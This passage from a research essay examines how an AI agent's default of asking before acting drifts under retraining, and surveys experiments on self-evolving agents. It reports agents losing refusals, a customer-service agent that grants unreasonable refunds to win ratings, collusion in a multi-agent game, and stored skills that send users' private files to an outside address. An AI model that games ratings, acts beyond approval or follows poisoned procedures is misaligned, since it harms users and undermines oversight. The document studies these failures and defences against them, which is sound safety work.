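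Evidence might also restore a default. In Gilboa and Wang's *Rational status quo* (2019), a decision maker has several theories, one of which is that their current choice is the best. They stay with that choice as long as this theory explains a database of cases better than any rival. Such an agent could leave B once enough bookings had gone wrong, even if one model still favoured B. However, an agent that no longer phones adds no new cases of phoning to its database, so the evidence for A may arrive slowly.

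### Remembering earlier options

Under another kind of rule, the agent refuses any option that every model ranks below something the agent turned down earlier. An agent that had swapped A for B would refuse C if every model ranked C below A, without having to decide whether A is better than B.

After retraining, this rule has a gap, because the company's update replaced A without the agent ever turning it down. The memory therefore has to include past defaults as well as refused offers, in a file that retraining doesn't alter. With A in the file, the company can reject C as a new default. It still can't reject B, which the first model ranks above A, or a default worth 2 minutes under the first model and 9 under the second. The default could move back and forth between such options indefinitely without ever being worse than an earlier one under both models.

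Gustafsson would object that an option the agent has already passed up is a sunk cost, and that only the options still available should guide its choice. This objection is good when the earlier option has gone. An agent that turned down the improved phone service, and later had only A and C to choose from, would have to refuse both. The objection is weaker against remembering a lost default, because the agent can still phone the staff. If the memory is limited to options that remain available, the unanimity rule already favours A over C whenever the agent compares them. The memory then helps mainly by keeping A on the list.

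### Which default to compare with

Researchers who study side effects have had to decide what to compare an agent's behaviour with. They subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when it changes its surroundings, so that it receives

r − β d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* compares three baselines.

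The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent only has to reach a certain square. With this baseline, the agent takes the dish off the belt, because the person eating it would change the world from its starting state.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But in another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. It collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

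Turner and colleagues' stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The penalty then counts each change once, when it happens, and the agent gains nothing by undoing it later. This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The remedy is to project the actual and baseline states forward with the agent inactive and compare the results. In simple grid worlds, this version avoided both kinds of bad behaviour when paired with a suitable measure of distance.

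*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* argues that agents should sometimes undo what they have done. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it on the way out, or the wind may knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when the agent opens the door, but does not offset that penalty when the agent closes it. The paper concludes that none of the existing baselines prevents harmful undoing while allowing the useful kind.

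Similar errors can occur with defaults, although the comparison is loose because these baselines are states of the world and a default is a pattern of behaviour. Suppose the maintenance agent originally proceeded alone in 3% of cases. The company has since replaced its boilers, and experienced caretakers in buildings without the agent now proceed alone in 6% of cases. The agent's latest default is 20%, and a proposed retraining would raise it to 22%.

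Compared with the latest default, the change is only 2 percentage points. As with the stepwise baseline, each move counts once and then becomes part of the standard for the next. Compared with the original default, the change is 19 points, but 3 of those points are warranted. A company that held the agent to 3% would prevent the warranted change along with the drift. Compared with the caretakers' current practice, which is closest to the inaction baseline, the excess is 16 points.

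That comparison is the most informative of the three, but it requires the company to keep some buildings without the agent, and those buildings may differ from the rest for other reasons. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* describes an extreme version of this problem. Where small actions have large and unpredictable effects, the world with the agent soon differs from the world without it in many harmless ways. A strong penalty on these differences then stops the agent from acting at all, and a weak one may fail to prevent real damage.

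If the company checks only how often the agent asks overall, it could miss that retraining has produced an agent that makes boiler repairs without approval and offsets them with pointless questions about light bulbs. Testing each version on the same set of requests and comparing the results for each type would reveal this.

### Freezing the default

The simplest way to stop drift is never to retrain the default. If A stays fixed, every exceptional action has to beat A under every model, however many exceptions the record contains. The protection Mandler describes then lasts as long as the models are accurate.

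The drawback is that a frozen default can become outdated. Suppose that after a reorganisation, staff rarely answer the phone. Phoning is now worth 1 minute under the first model but 3.5 under the second, which relies partly on older data. Booking without asking is still worth 9 minutes under the first and 3 under the second. Switching to booking would gain 8 minutes under the first model but lose half a minute under the second, so the agent keeps phoning people who don't answer. If phoning were worth less than 3 minutes under the second model, the rule would have let the agent book without asking. A frozen default therefore does the most harm where at least one plausible model is out of date, or where all of them share the same mistake. It is also a poor guide to requests that didn't exist when the company froze it, such as faults in a new kind of heat pump.

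Freezing the default can also stop the company from learning. Manski warns in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that institutions that defer to the status quo may never learn the merits of new policies. He explores "adaptive diversification", in which an institution spreads cases over several treatments and adjusts the shares as it learns. The random trials on cheap repairs suggested earlier would let the housing company do this while the default stayed frozen. If the results narrowed the range of plausible models enough, the rule would permit the better action without a change to the default.

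The problems of a frozen default are often easier to notice than drift. Staff can see a list of missed calls, but a drifting default may change by less than the sampling noise in each round. This is a reason to freeze the default where mistakes are serious and allow more retraining where they are minor.

### Testing every change against the original

As a middle course, the company could use retraining to generate new defaults but adopt one only if every plausible model ranks it above the original. *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2007) studies a similar but weaker requirement, that a chosen option be at least as good as a reference alternative.

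The table shows what different tests would allow if A was the original default and drift had since replaced it with B. Each pair of figures gives the value of a proposed default under the first and second models.

| Proposed default | Both models rank it above B, the latest | Not below A or B under both models | Both models rank it above A, the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (4, 4) | No | No | No |
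| Book alone, with a better choice of plumber (10, 4) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phone first, on a faster line (6, 6) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Book alone, after checking the repair history (10, 6) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A test against the latest default accepts the better choice of plumber, which builds on the drift, and rejects the faster line, which improves on the original. A test against the original does the opposite, and it would also have rejected B itself. When the company discovers that drift has made B the default, it should go back to A without waiting for both models to agree, because the unanimity rule would otherwise keep in place a default that nobody approved.

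Even if every change must beat the latest default under every model, a test against the original default is still needed. Real tests allow for some noise, so small losses can add up. If each round may lose 0.1 minutes against the previous default, 30 rounds can lose 3 minutes, whereas a test against the original never allows a total loss of more than 0.1 minutes. The models also change. A default that beat the original last year may be worse than the original under this year's models, and its successor can improve on it and still be worse than the original.

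A test against the original alone is not enough either. After adopting the default worth 10 minutes under one model and 6 under the other, the company could replace it with one worth 5.1 under both, and the replacement would pass the test. A company that wants to keep its gains has to run both tests.

A temporary agreement among the models can also change the default permanently. In the earlier example of a dripping radiator, the models disagreed about booking alone until the range of possible risks narrowed. Suppose new boilers also narrow it, so that booking alone passes both tests and becomes the default. Years later, the boilers have aged and the range is as wide as before. An agent with the original default would go back to asking, but this one keeps booking because the models do not agree that it should stop.

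The company can avoid this by repeating the test against the original every round and reverting when the agreement lapses. The agent would then behave almost as if its default were frozen and it made exceptions case by case. The only remaining advantage would be not having to consult every model on every request.

Both tests also need evidence that doesn't depend on staff who have become used to the agent, such as counts of mistakes found later. The company should test each type of request separately, because averages can mislead. A new default that saves a minute on each of 900 tap repairs but loses 500 minutes on one gas report still saves 400 minutes overall.

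Sometimes the original default will have become a poor standard while the models still differ on what should replace it. The unanimity rule can't settle this, and more retraining would do so only by accident. Someone at the company has to choose a new default and record the reasons, so that later versions have a standard that a person set deliberately.

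## What experiments on self-training and memory found

Since 2025, researchers have measured how language-model agents change when they learn from their own past activity. Most of these studies test whether an agent keeps refusing harmful requests as it gets better at its ordinary work, and few measure the similar habit of asking before acting. An agent's past can affect its later behaviour through its weights, a history in its prompt, or a library of stored skills.

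### Retraining the weights

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested several published systems before and after they trained themselves. In one method, Absolute Zero, a single model invents coding problems and tries to solve them, using no outside data. A Python interpreter checks the answers, and reinforcement learning rewards correct solutions and problems of a suitable difficulty. Training improved the models' performance. For example, the smaller coding model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 54.0% to 72.6%.

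Safety declined in every comparison. The first three columns below show the share of safe responses to harmful requests on three standard tests, and the last column shows how often the coding models refused to write malicious code.

| Starting model (Qwen2.5) | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, base | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
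| 14 billion, base | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| 7 billion, coding | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| 14 billion, coding | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

HarmBench has only 400 requests, so a fall of 4.5 points isn't much larger than its sampling error of about 3.4 points. The falls on SALAD-Bench, which has about 21,000 requests, are far too large to be chance. The loss of refusals is also clear, as the smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of 160 requests to refusing one. In separate runs of 200 training steps, tested every 10 steps, safety on HarmBench declined gradually.

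Shao and colleagues checked the problems and solutions that the model had generated and found ordinary coding tasks with no explicitly harmful content, so the model wasn't imitating bad behaviour in its own record. Training on code changed its responses to requests that the record didn't contain, presumably because coding and those responses depend on the same parameters. The odds rule doesn't cover this case because, under that rule, each type of request has its own record. Similarly, training the maintenance agent on tap repairs could change how it handles a smell of gas, even if the company left every gas report out of the data.

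To test whether the training objective mattered, the team trained the original coding model to imitate the correct solutions from the whole run. Its safe responses on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning. The team suggests that optimisation pressure may be a primary cause of the decline. The comparison shows that the training method matters, but both methods pushed the model towards solving coding problems, so it can't separate the effect of that pressure from other effects of further training.

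They also tried to repair the 7-billion-parameter base model with 1,000 pairs of responses from an existing safety dataset. Its score on HarmBench rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%. The gain is 13 requests out of 400, which could be chance.

Another system, SEAgent, learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks that get harder as it improves. After training, it completed the unsafe action in 55.3% of risky situations, up from 39.5%. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on CAPTCHA tests. Some of the overall rise may reflect greater skill, because the trained agent was much better at finishing tasks in general. But it also attempted unsafe actions more often in most categories, and it carried out harmful instructions that the original agent had refused.

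#### A habit lost over five rounds

In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model in five separate rounds. In each round, they generated about 300 programming tasks that the current version could sometimes solve, then trained it by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose every round, from 39.4% at the start to 61.5% at the end.

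The agent also had a habit of calling several tools at once, which saves steps. It did this more often in the second version but less in later rounds, and the rate was only 1.71% in the final version. Accuracy did not reveal this decline because it rose in every round. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are overall, did not reveal it either. Entropy fell most sharply in the first round and then stayed within a limited range.

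Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a learned default that shifts without anyone intending it, but the cause of the shift is uncertain. The team introduced a penalty for long solutions in the third round, and the tasks changed from round to round. The training used no reference policy, so nothing penalised the agent for abandoning earlier habits.

Kim and colleagues could partly restore the habit because they had kept the earlier versions. Training on attempts that contained multiple calls raised the rate by 16% (presumably percentage points) and cut the average solution from 53.5 steps to 36.6, but the score was slightly lower, at 59.6%. When they trained mostly on the latest version's attempts and mixed in some from earlier versions, the score rose to 62.3%.

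Training a model on its own output over many rounds can also destroy the ability that the training was meant to improve, as in the model-collapse experiments. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reports that, in runs of 5 to 20 rounds, a small code model fell below its original score with all six methods of choosing its training data. Filters that relied on an outside check generally delayed the decline longer than those in which an AI model judged the code.

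### When a model's own output preserves earlier behaviour

There is also good evidence that training a model on its own output preserves more of its earlier behaviour than training it on somebody else's. Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2025) studied catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses existing abilities as it learns a new task. They trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time, then measured the average change in accuracy on other tasks, including mathematics and two sets of safety questions.

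The table compares training a model to imitate a much larger model's correct answers with training it by reinforcement learning on its own answers. Each cell gives the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Imitating a larger model | Reinforcement learning on own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
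| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

To limit forgetting, the training data had to come from the current version of the model. When Chen and colleagues had a model imitate correct answers that its initial version had written, it still forgot a great deal. When they had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and learned the new task just as well. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that training on the current model's output preserved earlier abilities better than imitating successful answers from the initial version.

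Removing the KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions, so the penalty was not the main reason the models forgot little. A simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm also caused little forgetting in most cases, although models trained with it learned the new tasks less well.

#### Why the source of the data matters

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, explain the difference with a model that produces old behaviour with probability β and new behaviour with probability 1 − β. In the simplest case, the two behaviours don't overlap and the model already represents each correctly, so training only has to set β.

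If the model imitates examples of the new behaviour alone, training minimises log(1/(1 − β)). This is smallest when β is zero, so the old behaviour disappears even though the model still knows how to produce it. Suppose instead that the model trains on its own output, towards a target that contains the old behaviour with probability α. Training then minimises

β log(β/α) + (1 − β) log((1 − β)/(1 − α)),

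which is smallest when β equals α.

The maintenance agent's old behaviour is asking, which it does 97% of the time (β = 97%). If the company trains it only on examples of booking without asking, the first expression falls from 3.5 to zero as the agent stops asking. If the target is also 97% (α = 97%), the second expression is already zero, and it would rise to 1.08 if the agent asked only half the time.

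The second result therefore assumes a target that includes the old behaviour in the right proportion. A company whose reward favours quick bookings has a different target, and training the agent on its own output will move it to that target. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that TTT-Discover, a method that strongly favours high-reward outputs, can drop the old behaviour completely unless the KL penalty is strong enough. With another method, OAPL, how much old behaviour survives depends on how much of it a frozen reference policy contains.

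This may be why the KL penalty made so little difference in Chen and colleagues' experiments. They measured abilities on other tasks, which the reward didn't cover. By contrast, asking first and booking without asking are competing responses to the same request, so the reward directly favours one over the other.

Old examples help in both kinds of training. In imitation, if they make up a share λ of the data, the old behaviour settles at β = λ. When the model trains on its own output, they leave the target unchanged but guard against a small batch that happens to contain no examples of a rare behaviour.

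Chen and colleagues also found an exception in a simulation, where a starting model with only one kind of output lost slightly more of its old behaviour when trained on its own output than when trained by imitation (0.70 against 0.64, measured as lost overlap with the old distribution). Training on its own output preserved more of the old behaviour only when the model could represent old and new behaviour separately.

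#### Reconciling the two sets of results

Training on a model's own output can limit the loss of earlier behaviour without preventing it. Absolute Zero and FrogNano both train on the current model's own attempts, and both lost earlier behaviour. The ranking of methods is still consistent across the results. In Shao and colleagues' comparison, reinforcement learning lowered safety by 7 points and imitation lowered it by about 18.

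The measurements also differ. Chen and colleagues report an average over several tasks, so steady results in mathematics could hide a drop in refusals. They trained for one new task at a time, so their results are weak evidence about an agent that a company retrains every week.

Training an agent on its own behaviour can also make it safer if the training signal measures safety. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains a model to recover from its own unsafe reasoning. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it achieved better safety than a standard reinforcement-learning method with far fewer examples. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a loop that repeats this kind of repair over several rounds, collecting new failures each time because each retrained version fails in different ways.

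### A history in the prompt

An agent's behaviour can change without retraining. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) let models solve mathematics problems either with a coding tool or by reasoning without it. They had trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use the tool where appropriate, one with GRPO and one with DPO, a method that learns from preferred and rejected responses. They also tested Qwen3-4B without this training and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini.

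The models then worked through easy problems, and a record of their choices and rewards went into the next prompt. After r easy problems, the researchers tested them on hard ones. No weights changed between rounds. Each cell below gives tool use on the hard problems, then accuracy.

| Model | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3 / 59.2% | 41.4 / 52.2% | 32.5 / 55.4% | 26.8 / 52.9% | 22.3 / 52.2% | 17.2 / 45.2% |
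| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2 / 62.4% | 58.6 / 52.9% | 45.2 / 43.3% | 36.9 / 52.2% | 37.6 / 44.6% | 28.7 / 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 45.2 / 54.8% | 52.9 / 52.9% | 38.2 / 52.2% | 32.5 / 47.8% | 27.4 / 52.2% | 24.8 / 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6 / 32.5% | 47.8 / 26.8% | 45.2 / 19.7% | 45.9 / 22.3% | 49.7 / 26.8% | 47.1 / 25.5% |

In the GRPO version, tool use fell in every round, from 57.3% to 17.2%. GPT-4.1-mini's tool use fell about 11 points in the first round and then changed little, ending at 47.1%. Accuracy was lower at the end for all four models, but it did not fall steadily. The DPO version's accuracy dropped 19 points in two rounds and then recovered almost half of that in the third. The GRPO version had the same accuracy after one round as after four, although its tool use nearly halved in between. The percentages are all consistent with a test set of 157 problems, which would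 give each a sampling error of about 4 points. The decline in tool use is therefore much clearer than its effect on accuracy.

The rewards explain why the models learned to skip the tool on easy problems. Using the tool deducted 0.7 units, compared with 0.2 for reasoning alone, and a correct answer added 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using on an easy problem only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by about 42 percentage points, but on a hard problem 10 points were enough. Skipping it was often right on easy problems, and the models' mistake was to keep doing so on hard ones. The maintenance agent would make the same mistake if a history of successful tap repairs led it to book gas repairs on its own.

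Han and colleagues also had eight copies of a model play a game in which each decided whether to collude. Collusion was rewarded only if enough others joined in to meet a threshold, and every agent saw what the rest had done. GRPO training had lowered the collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7% when the threshold was four. Over three rounds, early successes increased collusion when the threshold was low, and early failures discouraged it when the threshold was high. Adapting to early results could therefore strengthen or weaken the trained habit.

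#### Memories of ordinary work

Shao and colleagues tested longer-term memory in SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises strategies from its past attempts and adds them to later prompts. They ran it with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on software bugs. The share of bugs it fixed rose from 46% to 60% on a subset of 50. Its refusal rate for requests to write malicious code fell from 99.4% before it had any memories to 54.4% afterwards, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

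A short instruction telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions brought the refusal rate back up to 66.9% without reducing the number of bugs it fixed. Deleting the memories should undo the rest of the change.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also finds that harmless memories can make an agent less safe. It attributes this to the memories mostly describing how to carry out actions. An instruction for lighting something, for example, may be harmless in one setting and dangerous in a household. An agent that retrieves only examples of getting things done has little to remind it that it can refuse.

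Memories that include ratings can have a stronger effect. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which past records linked a poor action with high satisfaction. In one run, GPT-5 took the unsafe action in 14 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. No model did so without the records. The researchers designed these records to mislead, so the figures measure how strongly a bad record can influence an agent, not how often such records arise.

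They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B, testing the agent on ten queries every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60 and then failed suddenly. In the ten rounds before the failure, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as a way to get high ratings, so the rating helped turn one exception into a general practice. Unlike the exceptions in the ratchet, this refund was a mistake from the start.

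Experience can make an agent's behaviour safer or less safe. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), a Claude Sonnet agent reflected on its rewards between rounds in four simple games. In a boat race, its score for safe performance fell within two rounds from 20, the best possible, to −10, the worst. Its ordinary reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so it hadn't traded safety for reward. In another game, its score for safe performance rose from −4 to 44.

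### Stored skills

A skill is a procedure that an agent saves, usually in a text file, and can follow in later tasks. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to install a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard set-up. Much later, somebody asks only for the standard set-up, and the agent follows the saved skill and sends that person's files too.

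To test how often this happens, the researchers ran four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) with up to six methods for creating skills, making 21 combinations. Each combination went through 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Nine tasks in each sequence were malicious and nine were related but harmless. The last three were harmless tasks in a new session, where the agent could no longer learn. After each task, they cleared everything except the skill library, so later harm beyond the normal rate had to come through the skills.

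All 21 combinations stored unsafe procedures, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there (14 according to a second AI judge). Harm rates varied widely by method. EvoSkill caused harm in 25.3% to 30.7% of new-session tasks, while SkillOpt stored unsafe skills but caused no harm in the new session with any agent. Skill learning also improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations and increased harm on malicious tasks in 17, so a company that chose a method only by its performance on harmless tasks could miss the danger.

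#### How much malicious experience it takes

When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that harmless memories weaken refusals, because the memory experiments tested whether agents complied with harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues tested whether agents did harm during ordinary work. Ordinary experience may make an agent more willing to follow instructions without making it do harm unprompted.

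A few malicious tasks were enough to increase harm. In two of the combinations, average harm rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The 16.0% baseline is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% average in the other test, but most of the increase clearly came with the first three malicious tasks. Mixing harmless tasks into the same updates made little difference, because the unsafe step stayed in the skill while other parts improved. A stored procedure can influence every later task that retrieves it, even if it came from a single case, whereas in a table of frequencies more ordinary cases would dilute a bad one.

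#### Checks at writing and retrieval

Mao and colleagues also built SafeEvolve, which checks skills at two points. When the agent writes a skill, a model rates the skill's risk and removes or narrows unsafe passages. When the agent later looks for a skill, the system ranks the candidates by usefulness minus risk. It also retires skills that have led to harm.

They compared it with other safeguards on OpenClaw and averaged the results over two methods of skill creation. The figures are shares of tasks in the new session.

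| Safeguard | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Same controls, judging usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, an existing tool | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP, which also protects usefulness | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve cut harm from 21.3% to 4.0%, but task completion fell by nearly 13 percentage points. Applying similar controls without regard to safety achieved more than three quarters of the reduction in harm, so much of the benefit came from managing the skill library more carefully. Agents using SecureClaw caused almost as little harm as those using SafeEvolve and completed many more tasks. SafeEvolve's clearest advantage is that agents retrieved far fewer unsafe skills, which might matter more in a longer deployment than in three test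 tasks.

All four agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, and the researchers wrote the malicious tasks to expose this weakness. The results show that harm can pass through a skill library, but not how often it would in a typical company. *SEABench* (2026) has a similar limit. It compares agents that can edit their own instructions, memory or tools with copies that can't, and counts a failure only when the copy stays safe. This is good evidence that the edits caused the failures, but the cases come from a stress test that searches for failures, so their frequency in normal use is unknown.

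### What the experiments isolate

The table lists the main comparisons by the mechanism each one tests most directly.

| Experiment | What carries the past | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, Absolute Zero | Weights | The effect of the training method on safety |
| Kim and colleagues | Weights | No single mechanism, because tasks and rewards changed together |
| Chen and colleagues | Weights | The source of the training data, and the presence of a KL penalty |
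| Han and colleagues, mathematics | Prompt | A growing history of easy problems, with fixed weights |
| Han and colleagues, collusion game | Prompt | How easily collusion succeeds when agents can see one another's choices |
| Mao and colleagues | Skills | Malicious experience, and checks on storing and retrieving skills |

None of these comparisons isolates sampling drift, because each includes rewards, filters or deliberately chosen experience. Most involve selection, but usually together with something else. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls selection that overlooks relevant constraints "a possible mechanism" of drift, which is suitably cautious. Mao and colleagues come closest to testing how exceptions become routine, since their agent keeps a procedure after the instruction that led to it is gone. But those instructions were malicious, whereas the ratchet starts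 from justified exceptions.

No experiment here tests a unanimity rule with a learned default, in which an agent consults a set of plausible models and falls back on a learned habit when the models disagree. The experiments in *Masked Erosion* don't test this either, because their gates determine which edits to accept, not which action an agent takes when it is unsure.

A direct test would refit the agent's default to its own record in each round and let the agent depart from that default only when all its models agree. The requests, costs and risks would stay fixed to rule out warranted learning. Some runs would store the reason for each exceptional action, others would omit it, and a third group would take no exceptional actions, to measure sampling drift alone. Given the figures from the simplest ratchet, the default should reach about 26% unapproved bookings after ten rounds without reasons,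 and stay near zero if the learner can use the reasons.
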